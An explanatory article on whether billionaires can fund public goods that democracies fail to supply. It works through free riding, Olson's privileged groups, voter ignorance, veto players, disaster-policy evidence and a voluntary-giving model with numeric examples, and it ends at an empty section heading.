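# Private wealth, public goods and democratic coordination: whether rich individuals can do what governments cannot

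## What is the argument for private wealth over democratic coordination?

Many things that would benefit nearly everyone, such as clean air or basic research, are hard to fund because people benefit whether or not they contribute. Governments fund them by taxing everybody. Some economists, philosophers and essayists argue that a very rich individual can fund them too, and sometimes do it better, because one person with enough money needs nobody's agreement. The dispute over that claim goes back at least to the American industrial fortunes of the nineteenth century.

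In *The Value of A Privileged Minority*, the economist David Friedman argues from the example of research on ageing. He had read newspaper reports that a few extremely wealthy people, including the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, were funding work on how to slow or reverse it. Friedman, who is old and likes living, would put a substantial part of his own wealth into such research if the money made a cure noticeably more likely, but he isn't rich enough to make that difference. Bezos probably is. A few billion dollars more, in competent hands, might improve the odds, and a cure would be worth so much to Bezos and a handful of other billionaires that they could sensibly fund the attempt themselves. Everyone else who grows old would then stand to benefit without paying for the research. Friedman calls the billionaires a "privileged minority" and himself a "free rider".

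### Public goods, free riding and coordination

A public good is something that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's use does not use up, such as published knowledge. Its producer has no way to charge for it, because people who don't pay can enjoy it anyway. Enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay is called free riding.

Free riding produces a collective-action problem. Suppose a hundred households live behind a river bank, and every $100 spent on raising it saves each of them $2 in flood damage, or $200 in total. If every household spends $100, each ends up $100 better off than if none had. But whatever the others do, a household that spends $100 gets only $2 of it back, so each is better off not paying, and the bank stays low.

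The households' incentives change if the bank holds only when all hundred of them raise their own stretch, and a complete bank saves each of them $200. A household that expects the others to build now wants to build too, because its $100 closes the last gap and saves it $200. If it expects even one neighbour not to build, it won't build either. This is a coordination problem in the strict sense, because people would gladly act together but each acts only if the others do. A credible promise or a public meeting may solve it at almost no cost. In the first village a promise achieves nothing, because a household that fully trusts its neighbours to pay still gains by not paying.

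People use "coordination problem" loosely for any failure to act together, including free riding, and the argument for private wealth uses it in this sense. Ageing research is a free-riding problem, and "democratic coordination" means citizens paying for things jointly through taxes and elected bodies. Money solves free riding directly, because the good exists once somebody pays for it. But when people fail to act only because they lack confidence in one another, a rich person's money may be irrelevant, or may help mainly as a guarantee that persuades the rest to act.

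### The argument in six steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some public goods are worth more to people, taken together, than they cost.
2. Large crowds will not pay for these goods voluntarily, because each member can free ride.
3. Governments, which exist in good part to solve this problem, often fail to supply them.
4. One person with enough money can pay for such a good alone and needs nobody's agreement.
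5. Some people that rich want the good enough to pay for it.
6. So private money supplies public goods that would otherwise be missing.

Few people dispute that valuable public goods exist or that large groups free ride to some degree, so the argument depends mainly on its claims about governments and the rich.

Friedman gives a neat reason for pessimism about governments. Electing the better candidate or lobbying against a bad law takes effort from the citizens who do it, but benefits everyone, including people who did nothing. Controlling the government is therefore itself a public good, so government, the usual remedy for free riding, is also subject to it. This is a reason to expect governments to go wrong, but it doesn't show that they have done so with any particular good, and they plainly supply a great many. The premise is that governments often go wrong, and a defender has to establish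 that case by case.

A rich person acting alone needs nobody's agreement, but this argument weakens when a project costs more than one fortune can cover. Friedman's own example involves five people, and for them he relies on what he calls a unanimous contract, in which each member of a small enough group may agree to contribute, knowing that nothing will happen if anyone refuses. This becomes harder as the group grows. *How to organise the one percent to fix climate change*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the richest one per cent as stuck in a "collective action trap" much like the one that stops ordinary citizens. Five billionaires might strike a deal over ageing, but the whole one per cent would need something like a government to coordinate them.

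The argument also depends on what the rich want. Friedman's example is appealing because his funders want the cure for themselves, so it requires no generosity. But self-interest only leads the rich to fund goods in which they have a large personal stake. It gives a billionaire in Seattle no reason to pay for malaria treatment in a country where they will never live. Paying for that requires generosity, which covers far more goods but is much harder to count on.

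Finally, the conclusion is about goods that would "otherwise be missing", and Friedman admits that his own example fits this description less well than it first appears to. Knowledge of how to reverse ageing is not a pure public good, because its funders could patent a treatment, keep the method secret, or profit from being first. Ordinary investors might therefore pay for the research in the hope of selling the result. Friedman says the public might then get its cure without any privileged minority, "or might not".

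### A weak version and a strong one

Writers who accept all six steps draw very different conclusions. The weak version holds that private giving adds something valuable at the margin, meaning that the next dollar given does some good beyond what already exists. The strong version holds that societies should therefore leave large fortunes untaxed, or at least not use taxes to keep fortunes from growing very large.

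The essayist Scott Alexander defended the weak version in *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy*, a 2019 post on his blog Slate Star Codex that replied to a run of articles attacking rich people's giving. Alexander says governments should exist, but he thinks the next dollar does more good in a charity's hands than in the government's. He also argues from pluralism. Hundreds of funders will try hundreds of different projects, and when the government drops something for a bad reason, as with President Bush's 2001 restrictions on money for stem cell research, someone else can pick it up. The economist Michael Spence (2024) takes a still milder position, that philanthropy can advance public goods but is no substitute for government action in areas like health and education.

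Alexander makes two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The first is between a gift and a yacht, and here the weak version of the argument is close to obvious. As he says, people who attack billionaires' donations more fiercely than their mansions give them a reason to buy mansions. The second is between a gift and the same money paid in tax. This comparison is harder, and the strong version depends on it.

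It also needs an extra step, because a fortune that escapes tax does not all go to public goods. Say the owner gives away a share *g* of every dollar that the state leaves alone, and that a dollar given does *k* times as much good as a dollar of public spending. Looking only at public benefit, leaving the dollar untaxed beats taxing it only if *g* × *k* is greater than 1. An owner who gives away a tenth has to give ten times as well as the government spends. (This leaves out whatever good the other nine tenths does as investment, which many defenders of large fortunes think is considerable.)

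For some purposes, *k* could be that large. Alexander calculated in his Slate Star Codex post that about 25% of billionaire giving went to global health and development, against about 0.9% of the federal budget, so a dollar of billionaire giving was nearly 28 times as likely to go there as a federal dollar. A reader who cared only about those causes could accept a *g* of about 4%, but one who also values pensions, roads and hospitals at home will credit the government with much more and get a far smaller *k*. The weak version of the argument doesn't depend on this arithmetic, since it takes the fortunes as given and concerns only what their owners should do with them.

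The philosophers Jessica Flanigan and Christopher Freiman come closest to the strong version in *Wealth Without Limits* (2022), which opposes raising taxes to prevent extreme wealth. They are responding to the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who holds that nobody should have wealth above some upper limit, and that billionaires' money would do more good if it went to disadvantaged people's needs and to solving collective-action problems. Flanigan and Freiman reply that billionaires are typically better placed than public officials to do both. They also think corporate leaders are more accountable to their fellow citizens than officials are. A few very successful gifts would establish the weak version, but a claim about what is typical has to hold for ordinary billionaires and ordinary public programmes. Even someone who accepts that claim could favour taxing the rich to raise revenue rather than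 to limit their fortunes.

Friedman's position is between these two. He thinks unequal wealth has the advantage of making some public-good problems easier to solve, and that this advantage is greater when the rich made their money through talent, because their projects are then more likely to succeed. But his view of taxes doesn't depend on the ageing example. He opposes transferring income from rich to poor mainly because he thinks such transfers are unjust and expects people to waste resources fighting over them, which economists call rent seeking.

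The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie is the oldest of these writers and the hardest to place. In *The Gospel of Wealth*, first published in June 1889 as "Wealth", he urged the rich to give their fortunes away while they lived, and wrote that "the man who dies thus rich dies disgraced." He argued that "the laws of accumulation should be left free" and called the millionaire a trustee for the poor, "doing for them better than they would or could do for themselves." This is the same confidence in the rich as in the strong version of the argument, expressed with a condescension few would show today. But the essay also welcomes heavy taxes on large estates at death. Carnegie wanted to let fortunes grow and have their owners spend them on the public, with the state taxing the estates of those who hadn't.

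Some donors still share Carnegie's confidence. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) reported on a *Wall Street Journal* article in which two wealthy donors, Bernard Marcus and John Catsimatidis, wrote that they could spend their money "more wisely" than politicians can.

### How much money is at stake

Forbes (2026) counted 3,428 billionaires in March, with a record combined wealth of $20.1 trillion, up from $16.1 trillion a year earlier. Elon Musk alone had an estimated $839 billion. The Center Square (2026), using the Forbes list, counted 989 billionaires in the United States, with a combined $8.4 trillion. The Swiss bank UBS (2026), which makes its own count, put the worldwide total at $19.7 trillion in December, also a record. Nearly three-quarters of the billionaires UBS surveyed plan to put more into "moonshots", long-odds bets on ambitious projects, over the next 15 years.

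The federal government spent $7.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The combined fortunes of all American billionaires, sold at their listed value, would therefore fund the government for less than fourteen months.

The rich give away far less each year than they own. The fifty Americans and couples who gave most in 2025 gave or pledged $22.4 billion, up from an inflation-adjusted $16.6 billion in 2024, according to *Chronicle of Philanthropy* figures cited in *Bill Gates was a top 3 philanthropist last year* (Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle, 2026). The federal government spends about $20 billion a day, so their giving for the year equals a little over one day of federal spending. The tally leaves out MacKenzie Scott, who says she gave $7.1 billion, because she has not supplied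 the details that the *Chronicle* requires, and it leaves out a $6.25 billion pledge to children's investment accounts by Michael and Susan Dell, as eJewishPhilanthropy noted. It also counts donors' gifts to their own foundations, which by law have to pay out only 5% of their assets a year.

In 2019 Alexander compared a federal budget of $4 trillion with about $10 billion of billionaire giving, a ratio of 400 to 1. The ratio has since fallen.

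| Year of giving | Federal budget | Giving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's 2019 estimate | $4 trillion | $10 billion | 400 |
| 2024, top 50 donors | nearly $7 trillion | $16 billion | a little over 400 |
| 2025, top 50 donors | $7.40 trillion | $22.4 billion | 330 |
| 2025, adding Scott | $7.40 trillion | $29.5 billion | 250 |
| 2025, adding Scott and the Dells | $7.40 trillion | $35.75 billion | 207 |

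The rows are only roughly comparable, because Alexander was estimating the giving of all billionaires. Campbell and colleagues point out that only 19 of the top fifty are on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans.

Alexander used the ratio to answer people who fear the power of big donors, calling their giving "a rounding error" beside government spending. The 2024 figures come from another Effective Altruism Forum post, *Are Billionaire Philanthropists Effective in their Altruism?*, which replies that the sums are still enormous given that only around 900 people, in a country of 342 million, decide on them. The small size of private giving is also a problem for the strong version of the argument, because donors who spend in a year what Washington spends in a day or two cannot take over much of what Washington does.

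For a single neglected good, though, private wealth should be compared with what the government spends on that good, not with the whole federal budget. Alexander's Slate Star Codex post gives the example of climate change. Starting from a government audit, he estimated that the United States had spent about $369 million a year on programmes aimed primarily at it, though he had low confidence in the exact number. In 2017 the foundation of William Hewlett, a founder of Hewlett-Packard, pledged $600 million. Spread over just two years, that pledge would fall below the government's annual figure, but one foundation's pledge is still of the same order of magnitude as the federal effort.

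## Why might a democracy fail to supply a public good its citizens want?

The usual case for government is that it can fund a public good without relying on generosity. In the village behind the river bank, the council bills every household $100, fines anyone who refuses, and builds the bank. Friedman (2004), in his lecture *Private and Political Markets Both Fail*, accepts this reasoning but points out that it assumes wise and benevolent officials. Real politicians and voters pursue their own aims, as buyers and sellers do. He thinks individually sensible choices leave everybody worse off more often in politics than in markets.

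That comparison is hard to settle in general, but the ways elected governments fail are better understood. Private money can get around some of these failures much more easily than others.

### Voters have little reason to watch the government

Taxes solve the village's problem only if the council spends them on the bank, so someone has to check that it does. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why voters in a large country mostly won't. Learning about policy takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so a sensible person may choose to stay uninformed, which economists call rational ignorance.

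Friedman puts the chance that his own vote decides an American presidential election at about one in five million. If the better candidate would make every American $1,000 better off, that chance is worth a fiftieth of a cent to the individual voter, which is hardly enough to justify reading a newspaper article. It is worth $56,000 to the 280 million Americans in his calculation as a whole. A careful voter therefore produces a public good but receives almost none of the benefit. When Friedman asks his students to raise a hand if they know the name of their representative in Congress, usually fewer than half do, and he usually doesn't raise his own.

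People with a lot at stake do pay attention. Friedman imagines a tariff on cars that gains the American car industry $1 billion and costs everyone else $2 billion. The winners are about ten actors, including the car makers, their union and a few politicians, and they raise 20% of their gain, or $200 million, to lobby for it. The hundred million or so losers raise only 1% of their loss, or $20 million, and the tariff passes. He made up the percentages, but it is plausible that the winners would raise a larger share, because ten organisations can agree to split a bill and a hundred million people can't. He had already concluded in *The Machinery of Freedom*, in a passage reprinted as Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2012), that a country's laws end up worse than its citizens deserve by their own values.

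The argument goes a bit too far, because if people weighed only their own fiftieth of a cent, almost nobody would vote, and millions do. A voter who cares about other people has reason to take some trouble, since the benefit to everyone comes to $56,000. Many political scientists also think that voters manage fairly well on shortcuts, such as the endorsement of a party or union they trust, and rival candidates have good reason to publicise each other's failures. Friedman himself noted an exception to a related theory, which he credits to the economist Gary Becker. It predicts that rich countries with few farmers will subsidise them at everyone else's expense, but Friedman had learned that New Zealand more or less doesn't.

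Rich funders have more reason than ordinary voters to study a question before deciding, because their decision settles where their money goes. But great wealth also puts them among the few who lobby for policies such as tariffs, rather than the many who lose from them. Paying for ageing research gets around voters' inattention to that one issue, but it does nothing to stop such policies.

### Majorities outvote people who care more

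Even well-informed voters can reject a project whose benefits exceed its cost, because a vote counts how many people want something, not how much they want it. Suppose a town of 100 citizens votes on whether to drain a mosquito-ridden marsh for $1,000, or $10 each in tax. The 40 people who live near the marsh value the plan at $40 each, and the other 60 place no value on it. The total benefit is $1,600, but the plan loses by 40 votes to 60.

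Now suppose the town votes on a $1,000 firework display that 60 people value at $12 each and 40 value at nothing. The 60 each gain $2 after tax, so the display passes 60 to 40, though it is worth only $720 to the town as a whole.

Burton Weisbrod's *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (1972, final version 1975) uses a weakness of majority voting to explain why charities exist. In his model, everyone pays the same tax for each unit of a public good, and a majority vote sets the quantity. The result is the amount the median voter wants, which leaves as many people wanting more as wanting less. Taxing people according to how much they benefit would in principle fix this, but Weisbrod thinks no government can do it, because officials don't know each person's benefit and people who expect to be taxed on it will understate it.

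People who want more of a public good than the median voter does can move, set up a smaller government of their own, or buy a private substitute, such as an air filter in place of clean air or a guard in place of police. They can also found a voluntary body to supply the public good itself. Weisbrod inferred that private bodies would usually supply a good first, while only a minority wanted it, and that government would follow once a majority did. He pointed to sixteenth-century England, where private philanthropy paid for schools, hospitals, bridges, toll-free roads and fire-fighting equipment when governments supplied very little of the kind. He offered this single-country example as suggestive, not as proof. He also expected private supply to be larger where people differ more in income and culture, because their wants would differ more too.

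The marsh residents could also bargain. If the 40 of them refunded the other 60 their $10 tax, the refund would cost each marsh resident $15 and still leave them $15 ahead, and nobody would have a reason to vote no. Or they could trade votes, which political scientists call logrolling. If a different 40 people valued a $1,000 footbridge at $40 each, a single bill funding both projects at $20 per person would pass 80 to 20 and leave every supporter $20 better off.

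But logrolling doesn't reliably pick the right projects. If each group valued its own project at only $24, the same 80 people would still vote for the bill, gaining $4 each, and the town would spend $2,000 on benefits worth $1,920. Casella and Macé (2021) reviewed the theory and evidence in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* and concluded that trading or selling votes is typically inefficient. They found more promise in rules that let each person move their own votes between decisions, so that a marsh resident could skip the fireworks and vote twice on the marsh. A constitutional two-thirds rule would have stopped the fireworks, but it would also have made the marsh even harder to drain.

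The marsh is a nearly ideal case for a rich funder, who can pay the $1,000 without the approval of the 60 residents who opposed draining it. The 40 who want it drained might fail to raise the money themselves, because each could free ride on the other 39. But a rich resident would probably also value draining the marsh at only $40, in which case the other $960 would have to come from generosity. Private money also can't solve the problem of the fireworks, because although it can add a good that the majority turned down, it can't exempt the 40 people who each pay $10 for a display they don't want.

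### Too many people can say no

Some projects fail despite majority support. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used the term "veto player" for any person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. In the United States these are the president, the House and the Senate, and in a coalition government they are the member parties. He argued that policy change becomes less likely as veto players grow in number, move further apart in their views, and each become more united internally.

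When a project needs approval from many bodies, occasional mistakes by each can block most good projects. Suppose a good project needs approval from 20 committees, agencies and courts, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking it. The chance that all 20 approve is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so nearly two-thirds of good projects fail.

This calculation assumes that the 20 bodies make their mistakes independently. If they all tend to object for the same reasons, a project that satisfies one will probably satisfy the rest, and the true figure is much higher than 36%. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, also warns against simply counting vetoes. A centre party in a coalition with a left party and a right party may hold a veto that makes no difference, because it will accept anything the other two can agree on. He also leaves out deals in which someone drops an objection in return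 for a promise on another matter, since allowing them would make almost any outcome possible. Politicians often make such deals, which is one reason systems with many vetoes still pass laws.

Vetoes seem to matter in practice. Tsebelis studied laws on working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies and found that countries with one or a few veto players passed significant laws more often than those with more. He doesn't say this makes them better governed. People who like a current law will want it to be hard to change, and the vetoes that block a new public good also protect existing ones.

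Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out the trade-off between approving good projects and blocking bad ones. Suppose two reviewers each independently approve 95% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If both must agree, about 90% of good projects and 4% of bad ones go ahead. If either can approve a project alone, nearly all good projects and 36% of bad ones go ahead. Requiring agreement makes more sense when bad projects are common or do a lot of damage.

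When rich funders act independently, a project needs only one of them to agree, because a project that one turns down can go to another. That suits medical research that will at worst waste the donor's money, but it is much less reassuring for a project that could hurt other people. Private money also avoids only some vetoes. A donor doesn't need a budget committee's approval, but still needs planning permission to build a railway and a regulator's approval for a new drug.

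### Elections come round too soon

Friedman uses black walnut trees to show why private owners plan beyond their own deaths. The trees take about 40 years to grow, yet a 60-year-old may sensibly plant them, because at 70 he can sell the land with ten-year-old trees on it. A politician can't sell an office, so one who accepts the political damage of building a flood barrier today will leave the credit to whoever holds the office in 20 years.

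In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential votes in more than 3,000 American counties over the five elections from 1988 to 2004, following each county over time and allowing for national swings. Raising relief spending after a disaster from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in that county. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on votes. Governments seem to have responded to this incentive. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

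Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. The margin of error is wide, from roughly $3 to $27, and they point out that an extra dollar would prevent somewhat less damage than the average one. But even $3 of prevented damage per dollar would be a good return.

Despite the title of their paper, "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy", Healy and Malhotra doubted that short-sightedness was the main reason voters failed to reward preparedness. Voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term than for longer ones. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes; money for things like clearing debris did not. On this evidence, voters respond more to cheques than to public goods, which weakens the incentive to supply public goods whatever the electoral timetable.

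Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, also dispute that reading. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Survey answers don't commit anyone to anything, but ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other ballot measures. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short suspect that voters hear about relief because it follows a disaster in the news, but seldom hear about prevention and so can't reward it. Politicians may be misinformed as well. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators typically think that the public cares more about relief. If this is right, the problem is voters' lack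 of information more than their impatience, which again suggests rational ignorance.

The standard remedy is to give long-term decisions to people who don't face elections, as many countries do by letting independent central banks set interest rates. But these officials still have careers to protect. Friedman argues that approving one harmful medicine will end a drug regulator's career, while the deaths of patients waiting for a good one get no publicity.

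The political philosopher Rob Reich thinks foundations can run long experiments that governments won't, partly because rich funders face no election. A large foundation could also afford preparedness spending of $195 million a year. But the walnut grower has a financial reason to be patient because he can sell the young trees, whereas someone who gives away a public good has nothing to sell. Donors can think 40 years ahead, but nobody pays them to, so whether they do depends largely on their character.

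### Some people have no vote, and no one can tax a country

A government can do exactly what its voters want and still neglect foreigners, future people and animals, none of whom can vote. Brian Klaas, a political scientist who is generally suspicious of billionaires, sets out their defenders' case in *Billionaires and the Power of Verticality* (2024). They argue that voters in rich countries won't let their governments spend huge sums on one disease in a poor country, but the Gates Foundation can do it anyway. Klaas thinks such giving works in large part because the money is concentrated. A billion dollars shared among all Americans is $3 each and changes nothing, but in Vanuatu it might reduce poverty in a lasting way.

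Voters do care somewhat about people outside the electorate. Weisbrod noticed that each generation of adults pays for the schooling of the next, which he described as a kind of social compact. Constitutions can add some protection. Germany's obliges the state to protect animals and the natural basis of life, with future generations in mind. But these protections last only as long as present voters and courts uphold them.

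A private funder can pay for malaria treatment abroad immediately, without voters' approval. But the patients have no vote over either the funder or the funder's government, so their interests count only as far as the funder cares about them.

Goods that cross borders, such as a stable climate, raise a different difficulty. The citizens of every country may want such a good and still not get it, because countries are like the households behind the river bank, but with no council to make them all pay. Treaties are the usual substitute, but a country can decline to sign one and still benefit from it. Some treaties address this by penalizing countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that hadn't joined.

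Like the United Nations, a rich person can't tax countries. They also can't make a government close its coal plants, and few could afford to buy them all. But they can pay for research on cheaper clean energy, and if that works, every government may find it easier to cut emissions.

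## Why can one rich person sometimes supply what a crowd cannot?

Every $100 spent on the river bank saves the village $200, but each household's share of that saving is too small to cover what it would spend. In a 1965 book on collective action, the economist Mancur Olson pointed out that someone with a large enough share of the benefit gains even after paying the whole cost, and everyone else then benefits for free.

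Suppose one landowner owns 60% of the land behind the bank. Each $100 of earth now saves the landowner $120, so they have reason to build the bank alone, whatever the neighbours do. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member has reason to supply the good alone. By his rule, a member will do so if their share of the total benefit is larger than the cost divided by the total benefit. The bank costs half of what it saves, so anyone who owns more than half the land will build it.

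The landowner will still build it too low. Each extra foot of height prevents less damage than the one before. The landowner receives only 60% of the savings, so the work stops once spending another $100 would save the village less than about $167. The village would gain from continuing until another $100 saved only $100. Olson thought small groups would normally fall short in this way, and by more when the largest member's share was smaller. He also expected the largest member to bear more than a fair share of the cost, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

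If nobody gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone, people have to reach some agreement. Olson thought a group small enough for its members to notice who was contributing might or might not manage this. In a very large group, nobody notices one missing contribution, so he expected the group to get essentially nothing unless someone could punish people for not paying, as a tax office can, or give something extra to those who paid. A large crowd with equal stakes has this problem. If one member acquires a huge stake, the crowd can become what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one person gains enough to pay for the good alone, and nobody has to organise the others.

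### Why a billionaire would pay more for a longer life

Friedman puts rough numbers on his ageing example. Besides Bezos, he names four rich men who were then between 54 and 70: Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and the investors Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Yuri Milner. He guesses that a cure for ageing would be worth well over $100 billion to the five together, and that they might reasonably believe $10 billion would buy a 10% chance of finding one. That chance would be worth more than $10 billion to them, so paying for it would make sense even if nobody else contributed.

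However, they come out ahead only as a group. If the cure is worth a little over $20 billion to each of them, a 10% chance of it is worth a little over $2 billion to each, so none of them would pay $10 billion alone. Even if four of them had already put in $8 billion, the fifth would have little reason to add the last $2 billion. If the odds rise in proportion to the money, his share would raise them by two percentage points, which is worth about $400 million to him. So the example depends on Friedman's unanimous contract. A single billionaire would pay the full $10 billion only if the cure were worth more than $100 billion to them.

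Friedman explains why a longer life might be worth sums like these. An extra decade may bring Bezos no more happiness than it would bring Friedman, but Bezos gives up much less happiness to pay a given sum. If two people would each give a quarter of their wealth for the same chance of a longer life, the one with $1 million would offer $250,000 and the one with $200 billion would offer $50 billion. Friedman notes that utilitarians also argue for taking money from the rich on the grounds that a dollar matters less to people who have many of them.

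The effect disappears if the public good pays out in cash. A reform that gave every American $1,000 would be worth as much to a bus driver as to Bezos, so no one would have an unusually large stake in it. Friedman concludes that privileged minorities are more likely to appear when the benefit is something like health, which people value in proportion to what they can afford.

Friedman's figures are guesses. If $10 billion bought only a 5% chance, the cure would have to be worth more than $200 billion to the funders to justify the spending. Olson's shortfall also applies, so private funding might start the research but would stop far short of what the cure justifies. Suppose each of the world's eight billion people would pay $1,000 for a cure, or $8 trillion in total. The five funders, who value it at about $100 billion, would stop once another $1 billion raised the odds by less than one percentage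 point. Humanity would gain from continuing until another $1 billion raised them by only about a hundredth of a point.

### A model of voluntary giving

Olson's argument shows when somebody will pay, but it is less helpful about how much people give when several might. For this, economists mostly use the model in *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) reports that by the 1986 paper's twentieth anniversary, only one paper in the *Journal of Public Economics* had more citations.

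Each person in the model divides their income between private spending, *x*, and a gift to the public good. *G* is the total of all gifts. A person's utility, or satisfaction, depends only on *x* and *G*, so nobody cares who paid for the public good. Each person chooses the gift that gives them the most utility, given what the others give. In an equilibrium, nobody wants to change their gift after seeing the others. Bergstrom and colleagues showed that there is exactly one equilibrium if people want more of both *x* and *G* as they get richer.

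Ten neighbours share a dirty lake. Each neighbour's utility is *x* × *G*, where *x* is the number of dollars that neighbour spends privately and *G* is the number of dollars all ten spend on cleaning the lake. Utility only ranks outcomes for one person, so 20,000 is better than 10,000 but not twice as good. Moving a dollar from private spending to the lake raises a neighbour's utility as long as *x* is larger than *G*. So a neighbour keeps giving until *x* and *G* are equal, and one whose whole income is smaller than *G* gives nothing.

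If each neighbour has $100, each gives $9.09 and keeps $90.91. The gifts also add up to $90.91, so private spending *x* equals *G* and nobody wants to change. Each neighbour's utility is 90.91 × 90.91, or 8,264. If the council instead taxes each of them $50 and spends it all on the lake, *G* rises to $500, each neighbour's private spending falls to $50, and each one's utility rises to 25,000. All ten prefer this, but none of them would give $50 voluntarily.

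Now suppose, without the tax, someone moves $5 from Ann to Bob, two of the ten. Ann cuts her gift to $4.09 and Bob raises his to $14.09. Both still keep $90.91, the lake still gets $90.91, and nobody is better or worse off. This is the neutrality result. Redistributing income among people who all give changes neither the public good nor anyone's private spending, provided nobody loses more than they were giving. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, point out that givers in the model don't mind which of them receives an extra dollar.

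Small taxes can fail for the same reason. If the council takes $5 from each neighbour for the lake, each one cuts their gift by $5 and the lake gets what it got before. The tax adds money for the lake only once it passes $9.09, the amount each neighbour was already giving. Real donors may cut back much less than this, but the example shows why a tax set well above what people were already giving is more likely to work than a small one.

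### What a fortune does for the neighbours

Neutrality fails when money moves from people who don't give to people who do. The non-givers spend less on themselves, and the givers spend part of the extra money on the public good, so *G* rises. Concentrating income can therefore raise supply. If nine neighbours have $10 each and the tenth has the remaining $910, the tenth keeps $455 and gives $455. The lake gets five times as much as it did when all ten had the same amount, and nearly as much as it got from the tax.

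The nine are much worse off, though. They have a clean lake but only $10 each to live on, and each person's utility is 10 × 455, or 4,550, compared with 8,264 when incomes were equal. Buchholz and Rübbelke show in *Improving Public Good Supply and Income Equality* that, for some preferences, unequal incomes with voluntary giving can even produce more of a public good than an efficient cooperative arrangement would, so a large supply doesn't prove that people are well served.

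The nine can gain from concentration. If they have $60 each and the tenth has $460, the tenth gives $230 and each of the nine gets 60 × 230, or 13,800, which is more than they got with equal incomes. Each has lost $40, but the lake is much cleaner. The nine do best when they have about $56 each, and they remain better off than with equal incomes and voluntary giving until they are down to about $20 each.

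The examples so far all divide the same $1,000. Suppose instead that nine people keep their $100 and the tenth invents something that raises their own income from $100 to $1,000 without taking anything from the others. The tenth person gives $500, and each of the nine gets 100 × 500, or 50,000.

| Incomes | How they fund the lake | Spent on the lake | Utility of each of the nine | Utility of the tenth |
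|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 each | Gifts | $91 | 8,264 | 8,264 |
| Nine have $10, one has $910 | Gifts | $455 | 4,550 | 207,025 |
| Nine have $60, one has $460 | Gifts | $230 | 13,800 | 52,900 |
| $100 each | Tax of $50 each | $500 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Nine have $100, one has $1,000, of which $900 is new | Gifts | $500 | 50,000 | 250,000 |

If the aim is a clean lake, a concentrated fortune does better than voluntary giving among equals, but no better than a working tax that can draw on the same total income. Whether the other neighbours benefit depends on how much the fortune took from them. They gain a lot if it came from new wealth, may gain a little if it took a modest amount, and lose if it took nearly everything.

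The table is based on a tax that works perfectly, which is generous to the council because governments often spend badly. Even so, the council would have to waste about two-thirds of the money before the neighbours did better with equal incomes and voluntary gifts, and about 45% before the nine preferred to have $60 each alongside a rich neighbour. But a council that never passes the tax, because voters are inattentive or someone has a veto, does worse than the rich neighbour in most rows of the table.

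The neighbourhood in the row with the new fortune is $900 richer than the others, so comparing it with the $50 tax overstates the case for private wealth. Suppose the council took $900 of the fortune and spent it on the lake. Everyone, including the inventor, would get 100 × 900, or 90,000. That is much better for the other nine than the inventor's voluntary gift. It is much less than the inventor's 250,000, but still far more than anyone got before the invention.

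This leaves out the effort and risk of making a fortune, and whether anybody would bother if the council took 90% of it. Someone who opposes taxing large fortunes has to believe that high taxes would prevent many of them from being made, or that the council would waste most of the money. The lake example can't settle either question, but it does show that a rich person's gifts can be good for everyone even when taxing that person would be better for everyone else.

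### In a large population only the richest give

Ten people with equal incomes all give something to the lake. If their incomes instead run from $10 to $100 in steps of $10, only the four richest give, for a total of $68. The fifth richest has $60, less than the lake already receives, so has no reason to add to it. If the neighbourhood is ten times larger, with ten people at each income, only the ten people with $100 give, and the total is about $91. The share of people who give falls from 40% to 10%. An efficient arrangement would spend half of everybody's income on the lake, which is $275 in the small neighbourhood and $2,750 in the large one, so voluntary giving falls from about a quarter of the efficient amount to about a thirtieth.

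In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (1988), the economist James Andreoni showed that as the population grows, the fraction of people who contribute to a public good shrinks towards zero, and only the richest still contribute.

Andreoni took this result as evidence against the model, though it could also be read as support for the argument that public goods depend on the very rich. In practice, giving to charity is widespread, and many donors are nowhere near the richest people in their country. He concluded that the model has "little, if any, predictive power" and that people must have other motives for giving. He later proposed one such motive, a "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving itself, apart from what the gift achieves.

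His criticism makes the model less useful to defenders of private wealth. They can't reasonably rely on its prediction that the rich will pay for public goods while ignoring its prediction that everyone else will pay nothing, since both come from the same assumption about why people give. Olson's simpler point still holds, because it requires only that someone would gain more from the good than it costs. A donor who enjoys giving may give more than the model predicts, but may also care less about whether the lake gets clean.

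### Rich people can free ride on one another

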